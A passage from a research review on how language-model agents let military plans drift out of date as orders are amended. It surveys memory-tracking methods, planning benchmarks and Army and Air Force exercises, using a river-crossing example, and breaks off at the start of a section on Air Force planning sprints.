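Fan and colleagues added this step, which they call a wrapper, to six memory and search systems and tested each on 60 questions from StateMemBench with two models. Accuracy rose by 32 to 67 points. Much of that gain came from giving the model the transcript and having it write down relevant information before answering. The tracing and the four rules added 15 to 32 points over a control prompt of the same length that asked only for a summary of relevant information. The wrapper helped most with two memory systems that scored close to zero without it, possibly because the researchers had not set them up well. On LongMemEval, the tracing and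 rules added 12 to 25 points for Qwen3.5-9B but changed DeepSeek's accuracy by only −5 to +5 points, so they may matter less for stronger models.

On the same questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.283 with StateMem and at least 0.567 with the wrapper. This result also favours rereading the original orders for each question, as long as they fit in the context window. A 250-word summary written before the model knew the question did worse than using no wrapper. An agent relies on the same kind of summary after compaction, because it has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will be asked.

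### Applying the changes before starting the task

Zhang and colleagues, who built the IntentFlux test of changing requirements, tried a remedy called StateForge. After each user message, a dedicated language model updates a list of the requirements in force. When it removes a requirement, it also removes any conclusions based on that requirement. The model that solves the task receives the list just before the latest message, and a final check of the answer's format can trigger another attempt.

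The table gives Qwen3.5-122B's average score on the 125 tasks under the medium load of changes. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. Both harnesses tested here shorten the history as it grows.

| What the model worked from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The final task, stated once | 0.778 |
| The conversation plus the true final requirements | 0.549 |
| The conversation plus StateForge's list | 0.467 |
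| A history compacted by the OpenHarness software | 0.392 |
| The plain conversation | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary by the Deep Agents software | 0.354 |

The two harnesses did about as well as the plain conversation, probably because a summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement without showing which one applies. StateForge closed about a quarter of the performance gap between the plain conversation and stating the task once. A tracker that made no mistakes would have closed another fifth. More than half of the gap remained even when the model had an exact list of what the user finally wanted.

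In that condition, the model still had the whole conversation in its context, including every value the user had replaced. When the task was stated once, the model received much the same list without the conversation. The control with equally long conversations showed that length explains little of the difference. The old text therefore seems to keep influencing the answer after the agent has a correct record. If so, a staff might do better to start a fresh agent from a consolidated order than to add a correct list to a long history. The risk is that, if the consolidated order contained a mistake, the fresh agent would have nothing to check it against.

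It is unclear whether StateForge's explicit list is the part that helps. Zhang and colleagues reran the tasks to compare StateForge with a plain recap of the conversation that used as many model calls and as much text. The recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference well within chance. The benefit may come from restating the task in any form just before the model answers. Even if the scores are equal, the list may be preferable because an officer can check numbered requirements more easily than a paragraph.

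A poor tracker is worse than none. In the same rerun, a tracker with 9 billion parameters scored 0.399, nearly as well as the one with 122 billion. One with 2 billion scored 0.156, far below the 0.367 that the main model scored from the plain conversation in the earlier run. The main model followed the bad list even though it had access to the correct history. Training on similar tasks later brought the small tracker up to about the level of the large one.

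### Checking the record against new evidence

StateMem and StateForge mostly deal with changes that somebody announces. PoS, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, also deals with what an agent sees for itself. Its record is a written belief state that lists the people and things that matter to the task, their condition and the relations between them. Each item has a source and a confidence level. The record also lists what the agent still has to find out and do.

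After each action, the agent drafts an update to its record. Before the draft becomes the record, a checking step tests whether it contradicts itself, as when it describes a microwave as both open and closed, or contradicts the evidence. The agent then corrects the draft. Another part of the software detects when the agent keeps acting without progress, whether by repeating an action or a cycle of actions or by changing things that don't bear on the gap it is working on, and gives it an instruction suited to that pattern.

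Luo and colleagues tested PoS on household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), longer office-style tasks with a growing amount of background material (LOCA-Bench), faults in large software systems (RCA-100) and medical diagnosis (ClinDiag). The table gives the percentage of cases each model got right with the plain history and with PoS.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus, history | Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS | Kimi-K3, history | Kimi-K3, PoS | GLM-5.3, history | GLM-5.3, PoS |
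|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 63 | 89 | 81 | 94 | 93 | 97 |
| LOCA-Bench | 44 | 56 | 70 | 74 | 63 | 71 |
| RCA-100 | 24 | 39 | 37 | 51 | 32 | 50 |
| ClinDiag | 39 | 45 | 49 | 55 | 47 | 52 |

PoS also beat the four other methods in every column, although on ClinDiag it led the best of them by only 3 to 6 points. These models are newer and stronger than those in most of the other experiments, so explicit records also help stronger models. The consistency checks mattered most where the agent's surroundings kept changing. Without them, Qwen3.7-Plus lost 15 points on ALFWorld, while no model lost a full point on ClinDiag.

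The checks increase token use. On RCA-100, PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus used five times as many tokens as the plain history. The same model writes and checks the record, so a misreading made while writing it could also pass the check.

In the river crossing, the patrol's report would contradict an entry saying that the road to site B is passable. The checking step should catch that, and the agent could then list the depth of the water as something to find out. The four tests show that checks help an agent keep up with a situation, but because the goal stays the same throughout each test, they don't show whether checks help when a commander changes the goal.

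### Letting ordinary code pick the newest entry

Simple code can decide which of two dated entries is newer. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, which stores a simple fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "crossing, time, 0400". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, code gives the old fact an end date and links it to its replacement. Searches then return only facts that have no end date.

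Yadav tested this on updates to software projects, such as renamed functions and changed settings, with 20 to 30 cases of each of four types. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases when it answered from an ordinary search of its notes. With MemStrata, the rate fell to 3% for one type and zero for the others.

Yadav also shows why software can't find superseded facts by looking for text similar to the new fact. On 98 pairs of sentences, contradictions scored slightly higher than rephrasings for similarity to the original (0.812 against 0.800 on a standard measure), because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

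Yadav develops MemStrata commercially. The test cases followed templates with one changing value each, which suits the method. Sentences that don't fit the pattern go to a fallback that uses similarity and a model's judgement. A fragmentary order that says "conform to the timings of 2nd Brigade" would go to the fallback. Versions of the system that relied on the model's judgement gave outdated answers in 25% to 60% of cases.

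Other results also favour code over a model for this step. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), a small Qwen model that reordered search results by time still returned an outdated value for 38% of queries. A fixed rule never returned an outdated value, though 11% of its results were wrong in other ways. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, divide the work in the same way, with a model selecting the relevant evidence and code applying the rule for settling conflicts. According to Poikarayil and colleagues, their comparison also changed the prompt, the format and the randomness of the model's output, so it can't isolate the code's contribution.

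Code can pick the current value only if it has information about the order of the values. *When Context Changes* (2026) proves that a reader without this information will pick the latest of three values only a third of the time. The code also needs each fact filed in the right place. *Ground Truth First* reports a case in which a passing cold replaced a permanent allergy in the record because the model had filed both under the patient's state of health. A staff agent could lose a bridge's weight limit in the same way if it filed both the limit and a two-hour closure under "route status". When the closure ended, the record would show an open route with no limit, even though the code had applied its rule correctly.

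### When the newest entry should not win

Messages can arrive out of order. If order 2 reached the agent after order 4, a rule that trusts the last arrival would put the crossing back to 1600. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* states this limit of its own rule, which keeps the latest value to arrive. *MemTxn* (2026) similarly warns that choosing the newest version doesn't establish what is true. Numbering the orders solves part of the problem, because code can sort them by number and detect that order 2 is missing when order 4 arrives.

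A later mention may not be a change. In *DuplexLedger* (2026), a study of agents that hold spoken conversations, a new statement replaces an old one only if it is about the same thing, was made later at its source and passes a test for being a real update. This rule would help when the neighbouring unit reports crossing at 0600, or when an officer says "the 1600 crossing" out of habit the day after order 4.

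An order may also make a real change without giving a new value. The code in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) marks a fact as superseded only when another active entry replaces it. This is a sensible guard against accidental deletion, but order 4 withdraws one time without supplying another, so an agent would have to look up the replacement before the rule could apply.

Reports can also contradict each other with nothing to show which is better. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for one object and a later check showed which was right. A store that kept only the last report could never show the conflict. When the record held both locations until the check arrived, 97.9% of the answers after it were right, compared with 57.1% when the model had all the reports to read. If two patrols disagree about the road to site B, the record should likewise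 keep both reports until a check settles the question, so that the staff knows the road's condition is uncertain.

*LatticeMind* (2026) uses code to weigh the evidence and time of each claim, asks a model only to break ties, and keeps the losing claim marked as contested or superseded. *StateFuse* (2026) also preserves disagreements, and attributes its results more to showing those disagreements than to any accuracy advantage of its design.

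Software first has to detect that notes conflict. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the note collections that contained a conflict. Such a detector could also miss the conflict between "Road to site B open" and "water over the culvert at the bend", which contain no opposing words.

### Assumptions with an expiry date

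These rules take effect only when a message arrives, so even a perfect record of the orders would not keep the bridge trucks off a flooded road that no one had reported. Even after a report comes in, the change may be hard to apply, as Chao and colleagues found in STALE, where most memory systems scored below 10%.

One partial remedy is to give each planning assumption a date after which it no longer counts as confirmed. The assumption would then come up for review even if nothing had contradicted it. In the earlier example of rain on a supply road, with two revision cycles a day, the chance that the road was passable would be 73% after one day and 66% one cycle later. A commander who wanted at least a 70% chance would have the assumption expire after one day.

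Suppose engineers drove the road to site B at 1800 on day 2. The assumption would expire at 1800 on day 3, and the agent would flag the departure times that depend on it and ask for someone to check the road. The check might not have found water, depending on when the river rose, but the staff would at least have had a recent report. The flagged times should stay in the plan, because an expired assumption may well still be true.

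In StateMem, the model can attach a trigger to an entry when writing it, which makes the entry relevant on a certain date. Fan and colleagues report no separate results for these triggers, so it is unknown how reliably a model would set them. *Ground Truth First* sorted facts by how quickly they change, and only 120 of 161 ended up in the expected class, which gives some reason for caution. A model that treated the state of a road as permanent, like the height of a hill, would set the wrong date or none.

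*FadeMem* (2026) takes a different approach. It reduces the weight of an old note when a newer one contradicts it, and the reduction grows with the time between the two. With an illustrative seven-day window and strength of 1, the old note keeps 37% of its weight if contradicted after a week, but 87% if contradicted after a day. The amendments a staff receives in the middle of an operation follow each other quickly, so they would hardly weaken one another. An old assumption that nothing contradicts would not weaken at all. A stated date works in both cases and gives an officer something to question.

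### What an entry would need in a staff's record

These results suggest what each entry in a military record should contain, though this is an inference because none of the experiments used military orders. The table shows two entries from the river crossing as they might stand on the evening of day 3.

| Field | Crossing time | Road to site B is passable |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 1600, day 5 | Assumed yes |
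| Source | Order 2 | Assumption behind order 1 |
| Issued and received | 0700 and 0740, day 3 | Engineers drove the road at 1800, day 2 |
| Previous value | 0400, from the day 1 order | None |
| Who may change it | The division | Any unit that has seen the road |
| Expires | Only by a further order | 1800, day 3 |
| Entries that depend on it | Building start, bridge trucks, main column, fuel point, no-fire area | Bridge trucks, main column, fuel point |

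The record includes the previous value to handle orders like order 4. It lists the time of issue separately from the time of receipt so that the agent can place late messages correctly in the sequence of orders.

Researchers have given the least attention to who may change an entry, since most of the rules described here compare times or evidence. In a conversation with one user, anything the user says can change the record. A staff agent hears from the division, neighbouring brigades, patrols and its own officers, and each has authority over different entries. A patrol can establish that a road has flooded, but it has no authority to move the planned crossing. If the record states who may change each entry, code can reject an unauthorised change and pass the conflict to an officer.

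Some fields are easier for an agent to fill in than others. An order's heading normally gives its number, the issuing headquarters and the time, and software can copy these without a language model. Dependencies and assumptions have to come from the text or from the staff, and assumptions often don't appear in the order. StateMem's results with dependency flags suggest that a model will get some dependencies wrong, so officers might enter by hand the few assumptions that could stop the operation if they proved false.

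## Tests of language models on military planning tasks

Most published tests of language models on military planning measure how well a model reads orders and works out what they require, which an agent must do before it can keep a record like the one above. Few make a model change a plan it has already written, and those that do either allow only a few changes or have software supply the current situation every time.

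### One brief from one set of documents

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a solution. Each of the ten invented crises comes as a packet of ten to twelve documents, including the initiating order, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and running staff estimates. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. The model reads the packet once and writes one brief of at most 3,000 words, which it never revises.

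Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten scenarios, and another language model graded the briefs against them. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta, got 62% of the items right. All models did best on what the documents stated outright and worst on the parts of a brief that look ahead:

| Part of the brief | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% |
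| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and named areas of interest | 38% |
| Commander's critical information requirements | 31% |

A staff uses the parts in the last two rows to tell when a plan must change. A critical information requirement is something the commander must know to make a decision in time, and a named area of interest is a place the staff watches to learn it. A decision point is the time or place at which the commander must choose, for instance between the main plan and a branch. For the river crossing, the requirement might be whether the road to site B can carry the bridge trucks, and the decision point would be 1700 on day 4, when the trucks have to leave.

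A staff that wrote these down on day 2 would have had a reason to send a patrol along the road and known which decision the patrol's report affected. An agent that left them out might file the same report as routine. Omissions on day 1 could therefore result in a plan that no longer matches the situation on day 4. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues expect missed points to carry through the rest of a plan, but their test ends at the first brief.

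About 60% of the failures were outright omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. Both shares are rough because the researchers sorted the failures by keyword and left 28% of them unclassified. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to find because there is no wrong line to see. The requirements also list mistakes that a brief should avoid. In the section on known facts, models made the listed mistake 44% of the time, for example by treating an unconfirmed report as fact. An assumption can therefore lose its label in the first version of a record, before the record is amended or compacted.

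It is unclear how a human staff would score, because planners graded some of the models' briefs but wrote none themselves. Their grades agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The word limit accounts for some of the omissions, since GPT-5.4's weighted score rose by 0.123 when the limit was removed. But the two weakest parts were also weak in briefs that never reached the limit.

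Scale AI, which published MA-Bench, has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies Donovan, a system that officers used in a wargame described in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). Scale has released the packets, requirements and graded briefs so others can check the scores, and judges from two other providers ranked the models in nearly the same order. These checks don't address Scale's choice of which planning skills to measure.

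A test on a single brief gives some idea of how many errors a record contains at the start, but not of how many later changes an agent will miss. An agent with fewer initial errors may miss more changes. In the earlier example of a plan with 200 entries and eight revision cycles without repair, an agent that starts with 20 wrong entries and misses one change in twenty would end with about 16 wrong entries. An agent that starts with a perfect record and misses one change in five would end with about 25, although a test on day 1 would favour it.

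### Missing and contradictory reports

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' decisions get worse as their information becomes incomplete or contradictory. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models for a course of action in each. Three language models scored the answers from 0 to 1 for choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly units. The researchers then ran every scenario again with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the information missing, and again with the same shares replaced by conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

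Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with full information, at 0.84. It scored 0.82 with a fifth of the information missing, 0.74 with two-fifths missing and 0.52 with three-fifths missing. With two-fifths of the information contradicted, it scored 0.48. False information therefore seems to do more harm than the same amount of missing information, which fits the earlier experiments on superseded facts. This is an argument for having a staff agent mark doubtful entries as unknown instead of leaving the old values in place.

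Li and colleagues also read the answers to see how the models went wrong. When much of the information was missing, models tended to reduce the problem to what remained, such as a comparison of troop numbers, and did not ask for more. When reports conflicted, models usually followed one and ignored the contradiction, which in a planning agent would hide the disagreement from the staff.

A rerun with contradictory reports resembles one revision cycle, since the model has to act on information that is no longer consistent. It is harsher than most cycles, because orders and reports would seldom contradict two-fifths of a plan in half a day. The model also starts each run without seeing its earlier decision, so the test can't show whether it would keep following an outdated plan.

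Some of the drop may be unavoidable. Where a false report replaced the correct detail, the scenario may no longer have contained enough information for anyone to find the best answer. Li and colleagues did not test officers on the same material. Another weakness is that all three judges scoring the answers were among the nine models tested. The researchers compared the judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but only on legal judgments, not on the quality of the tactics.

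### Courses of action in StarCraft II and at Fort Irwin

COA-GPT, a system from the US Army Research Laboratory, revises its plans. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write courses of action for a simulated battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. A friendly task force had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The model assigned one command to each unit.

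A commander then gave feedback in two rounds, with the same wording every time. In the first, the commander ordered both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. In the second, the commander sent the scout unit alone to one bridge and split the other ground units into two groups to advance on the enemy's artillery. In the example that Goecks and Waytowich show, the aviation units still had their first-round task after the second round. This is a small instance of what a fragmentary order requires, although the second instruction explicitly excluded the aviation from the change.

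Average scores rose with feedback, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average. Both rounds of feedback took place before the battle began. Goecks and Waytowich write that COA-GPT can update plans during a mission, but in these trials each unit followed its first command until the fighting ended. The system lost more friendly units than the other methods, and the researchers suggest a likely cause is that the other methods could all adjust their commands during the battle. The enemy also kept to fixed positions and one patrol route, so the situation changed less than it would against an opponent who reacts.

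The laboratory took a later version to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Its news release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes an interface that lets leaders at several levels direct the system by drawing on a shared map. The release claims that planning time could fall from days or hours to seconds, but it gives no scores and mentions no trial in which the system revised a plan during an operation.

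### Two events at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf, in *Military Strategy Magazine*, describe two events at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, which ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Their article opens with a long fictional scene in which an AI presses an officer to authorise a strike.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame set in the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged the team that had Donovan from using it. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan, and the plan it gave did not account for limits on resources. About thirty minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan was flawed. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it delayed changing the plan.

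In this case the people were slow to revise the plan. An agent that corrects its record after the patrol reports a flood would not help if the staff kept following yesterday's version. The wargame is weak evidence of how often that happens. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they do not report the number of turns or players or give a measured comparison with a team working without Donovan.

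On 1 July, Army strategists in an exercise wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the strategists nor the model, Donovan, mentioned Taiwan, which was also absent from the exercise materials. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason their way to a consideration that is absent from the material, but one session with one model can't establish that. In MA-Bench, newer models passed 33% of the items that appeared in no document and required inference, so the ability seems weak but not absent.

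Wilcox and Metcalf also mention an earlier experiment with staff officers from US Army North, which found that language models lacked reliable memory beyond their context windows. This finding is the most directly relevant to state drift, but they do not describe how the experiment measured memory.

### Simulated conflicts with many turns

In most simulated conflicts, the software gives the model the current state, although the simulations can run for dozens or hundreds of turns and so look closer to a staff's situation. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight each other with only part of the map visible. Under the instructions, the models keep no memory between turns, and the software supplies the current board and the turn in which each model last saw each enemy building. Only the diplomatic messages last for the whole match. In *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a model commanding units on a hexagonal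 grid has to query the game for information before it acts. Neither test requires the model to keep its own accurate record of the board.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played 329 turns of simulated nuclear crises with a memory of earlier turns. The memory was designed to fade, except for cases in which an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions. The study therefore shows how models behave with that kind of memory, but not how well they would choose what to keep. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also simulated a conflict over several turns, but it scored the models' choice of targets, including how many were civilian.

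Other systems work on the plan before anyone carries it out. *IFPV* (2026) describes agents that write an operational plan and test it against a simulated opponent. Their mission success was 19.4% better than that of a model planning in a single step. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025), agents write the part of an operation order that describes how units will move, and the paper compares an example with a human expert's version. Neither task has a commander amend the order after issuing it.

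The closest match to this problem is *SAGA* (2026), in which an agent builds an empire in a strategy game. Every six turns, one language model compares recent events with the goals set at the last review and writes a summary, and a second model call uses the summary to set new goals. An emergency, such as an attack, triggers an early review. Without early reviews, the planner keeps ordering expansion while the empire is under attack.

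The agent in SAGA therefore works from goals that can be several turns out of date, much as a staff works from the last approved order. The interrupt works like a decision point. But the agent sets its own goals and sees the current state of the game at each review, so it never has to reconcile successive orders from others.

### The missing experiment

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that a single test would not be enough, even if it were realistic. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume a system stays the same until somebody declares a change. An agent that accumulates notes can change without anyone declaring it. In their example, a system maintains a picture of shipping across several watches and passes on its own inferences together with sensor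 observations, without distinguishing them. Because the software version is the same, nothing prompts a new test. Their argument is based on the properties of agents, not on trials, but the effects of rewritten notes described earlier give it some support.

An experiment on state drift would therefore have to test the same agent repeatedly as its notes age. It could start with an order for one brigade and run for eight revision cycles, two a day. The table gives a possible script based on the river crossing. The script numbers its orders separately.

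| Cycle | What the agent receives | What a correct record would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 1 names a new crossing site | The new site, with every dependent entry worked out again |
| 2 | Routine reports, one giving a neighbouring unit's crossing time | No change |
| 3 | Order 2 postpones the crossing by twelve hours | The new time, with the old one kept on file |
| 4 | A report that undermines an assumption, with no new order | The orders as before, with the affected timings in doubt and a question for the division |
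| 5 | Order 4, while order 3 is still missing | Order 4 applied as far as possible, and a request for order 3 |
| 6 | Order 3, and two patrols that disagree about a road | Order 3 in its proper place, and both reports kept |
| 7 | Order 5 lifts the postponement without giving a time | The original time, with all other changes intact |
| 8 | Order 6 switches to a branch to which a restriction from day 1 applies | The branch in force, and the restriction with it |

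Cycle 2 tests whether the agent corrupts entries that should stay unchanged. Cycle 4 contains the silent change, and the script could include several more, some of which are reported to the agent only a cycle or two later. Because the tester knows when each change happened, they can distinguish a late report from one the agent ignored.

The eight cycles also need enough text to force the agent to compact its history. MA-Bench's largest packet has 243,000 characters, or roughly 60,000 tokens, well below the 160,000 at which the software compacted in one of the long-run experiments. Several days of reports from every staff section would make up the difference. The test could use a simulated clock instead of running for four real days.

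Four groups would receive the same orders and reports:

- **An agent with its own notes**, which it keeps from the first cycle to the last.
- **A fresh agent in each cycle**, which reads the complete file of orders and reports.
- **A fresh agent with a correct consolidated order**, which reads only that and the reports.
- **Staff officers**, who keep the plan in their usual way.

Comparing the first two groups would show how much harm comes from carrying notes forward. The second and third differ mainly in whether the agent must work out the plan from its amendments, much as Zhang and colleagues compared a changing conversation with a single message. The officers' results would show what error rate a commander already accepts. In half the runs, the tester should replace the first record with a correct one, so that mistakes in the initial reading aren't counted as drift.

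After each cycle, the tester would save the agent's record and count its errors as described earlier. Questions such as "is the road to site B open?" should go to a copy of the agent, because asking the original could prompt it to check the road. The tester should also ask the copy to produce something, such as tonight's movement schedule, since models sometimes have the right fact and act on the wrong one. The tester should score divergence from the orders separately from divergence from the situation, since correcting one can cause the other.

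Fan and colleagues count a failure as drift, in their narrower sense, only after ruling out other causes, and they drop cases whose cause they can't identify. In tests of military plans, every wrong entry should stay in the total, whatever its cause. Some errors would still need a diagnosis, but only to help choose a remedy.

The correct versions of the plan would take the most work to produce. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a planning team needs a week or more to write one mission analysis brief. The designers could generate most of the answer key with code if they wrote the plan as a small program, as Fan and colleagues did with their conversations, so that each order updated the timings that depend on it. Officers would then have to agree only on the entries that need judgment, and the tester could score those separately because experts may differ on them.

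A fixed script gives every agent the same test but leaves out the consequences of an agent's mistakes. If an agent sent the bridge trucks to the wrong site, the next reports would still describe trucks at the right one. Measuring how a wrong record affects later events would require a simulation that responds to the agent's orders, or an exercise with real units.

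## Observations from exercises and fielded military systems

In exercises, unlike in scripted tests, staffs act on what the AI produces, and those actions affect later events. But exercises are rarely measured carefully. Since 2025, US forces have tried language models and other planning software in several exercises. The published accounts mostly report speed, sometimes the share of workable plans, and apparently never how many plan entries were outdated after several days.

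### An AI as corps headquarters

An exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College came closest to having an agent keep a plan for days. Thad Weist, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches tactics there, describes it in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division in a simulation that included a river crossing.

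A division staff needs a corps headquarters above it to issue orders and answer questions. The college had one person for this job, a medical service officer with limited experience in targeting and reconnaissance planning, so the faculty had an AI agent write the corps's products. They gave it the corps operation order, Army doctrine, manuals on Chinese tactics, and the division's own running estimates, briefing slides and target lists.

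The agent issued 24-hour updates on all three divisions in the simulation, along with intelligence reports and assessments of damage to the enemy. Some of this was good staff work. When the faculty had a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the agent wrote two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open along the boundary between the units, though nobody had told it that a delay in one place creates a weakness in another.

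The faculty also fed the agent's summaries back into the system for reference. By day three it was predicting the enemy's order of march, pace and likely objectives five days ahead. Weist calls this the most significant discovery of the exercise and attributes it to a compounding effect of the AI's "iterative learning". The model probably just had more text to draw on, much of which it had written itself, and had not learned anything in the usual sense.

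Weist did not measure drift, and in this exercise it would have been hard to define, because the AI was partly inventing the scenario. It reported a mass migration that caused unrest behind the division, and new rocket systems near the crossing sites. An exercise needs somebody to make up such events, and an agent that rereads its own inventions will keep the story consistent. In a real headquarters the same loop could carry a false detail forward. A hypothetical sequence shows how:

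| Day | What the agent writes | What the statement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket launchers may be moving towards the crossing sites | A guess from enemy doctrine |
| 2 | Rockets near the crossing sites can hit both bridges | The day 1 summary |
| 3 | The enemy will counterattack on day 8 under cover of its rockets | The day 2 assessment |

By day 3 the forecast looks well supported because it agrees with two earlier documents, but all three go back to the same guess. Repeated summarising caused similar losses in the long-run experiments, but here a staff also reads the text and acts on it. Weist writes that the rocket reports made the students' intelligence cell concentrate on particular areas, which was useful training. A real division acting on the same reports would be sending its drones to look for launchers that nobody had seen.

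The agent also reported the damage from the division's strikes, so it could record a rocket battery on Monday and its destruction on Wednesday without sensor data for either. The repair rate for such an entry would be close to zero, because only the agent that wrote it could contradict it.

Weist doesn't say how the five-day projections compared with what the simulated enemy later did. Some of the projected days fell within the two weeks, so a college that kept the summaries could easily check the projections against the simulation's log.

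The volume of text makes checking by hand harder. Intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years but averaged 20 with the AI. They included updates to the commander's intent. Unlike a short fragmentary order, a 20-page update looks like the whole plan, so a reader who doesn't find a restriction from the first order in it may assume the restriction was lifted.

Weist warns that language models invent plausible damage assessments, threat projections and intelligence questions even when they have structured documents to work from, and that officers short of time may accept them. He still counts it as a gain that one officer without expertise in fires or intelligence could produce guidance in both, but that officer was also the person least able to spot errors in it.

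### Combat power and the list of units

A second experiment at the college shows how much one outdated entry can matter. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, Weist and two student officers describe a wargame in which an AI judged the result of each move. In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The AI's result left the friendly side at 75% strength and the enemy at 40%, which the staff thought far too favourable.

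The AI had assumed that all the supporting aircraft and artillery were available, as its documents stated. The planners had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect. They ran the turn again with weaker support:

| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

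Weist and his co-authors conclude that the AI's first answer was sound and that it exposed a hidden assumption in the staff's work. The second conclusion seems right. On the first, the reruns show that the answer depends sensibly on the inputs, but not that 75% is correct. The reruns give one figure per setting, so part of the difference between settings may be ordinary variation between runs.

The same table can be used to estimate how much a stale record distorts a forecast. If an order has moved the artillery to another division but the agent still lists it, the agent would forecast 75% when its own method, given the right facts, would forecast closer to 65%. If the aircraft have gone too, the error is 20 points, which is more than the sum of the two separate errors. Weist and his co-authors similarly want units to keep their documents meticulously accurate, above all the task organisation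 (the list of which units serve under which headquarters), because the AI calculates combat power from it. In the river crossing, order 3 changes the task organisation by replacing the bridging company.

They also found that more detail could make the results worse. A prompt that listed every friendly action, function by function, gave results that consistently favoured the friendly side, while a shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks gave more realistic ones. This complicates the case for giving an agent a full record of the plan. The long prompt possibly skewed the results because it contained a lot about friendly forces and little new about the enemy, and a detailed plan record would have the same imbalance. One wargame isn't enough to settle the question, but a staff could reasonably use the full record to maintain the plan and a shorter extract to judge how the fight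 will go.

### A brigade at Fort Polk

The college exercises used students and a simulated enemy. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI against a live opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, the brigade had spent a year giving each staff section its own assistant, using language models trained on joint, Army and division doctrine.

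Col. Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, said his staff could send out a warning order less than half an hour after receiving the division's operation order. Battalions finished their defensive plans 72 hours early, which gave them time to rehearse and add obstacles. Over ten days, AI also processed more than 25,000 spot reports (short messages from soldiers or drones about what they have seen), an average of about one every 35 seconds.

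Bell did not let the AI develop courses of action because, he said, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". He did think they could help test a plan that people had written. He was judging their ability to plan, so it remains open whether they could keep a finished plan current.

The AI's two jobs carry different risks. A warning order starts from one new document, so the AI has little to confuse it with. Drift from the actual situation would likely begin in the stream of spot reports, for example if the AI counted the same enemy vehicle twice or recorded an old position as a new one. Bell said the reports helped the brigade respond faster than its opponent, but he did not say how many the AI misread or overlooked. They arrived too fast for any staff to check more than a sample.

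A plan finished early has more time to go out of date. At two revision cycles a day, a plan completed 72 hours before the fighting has to be kept current through six cycles. Bell's battalions used the extra time well, but finishing early helps only if someone keeps updating the plan until the enemy arrives.

Assistants trained on doctrine can also be out of date before the operation begins. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes a case at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, the Fort Leavenworth office that writes Army manuals. An AI there used an outdated manual to write a question for a doctrine test, and the person preparing the test caught the mistake only because they were an expert on the subject.

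An outdated manual is hard for a model to detect because it is complete, official and consistent with itself, and nothing in its text shows that a newer edition exists. Stenson doesn't say whether the AI took the old version from a document library or reproduced it from its training. The difference matters because withdrawing the old file from a library would not remove what the model learned in training. The directorate has people review every line, which works for an office of doctrine experts but would be much harder for a brigade staff working overnight.

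### The Air Force's planning sprints

The most quoted figures on AI and military planning come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each DASH experiment, software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and operators try them on invented problems.

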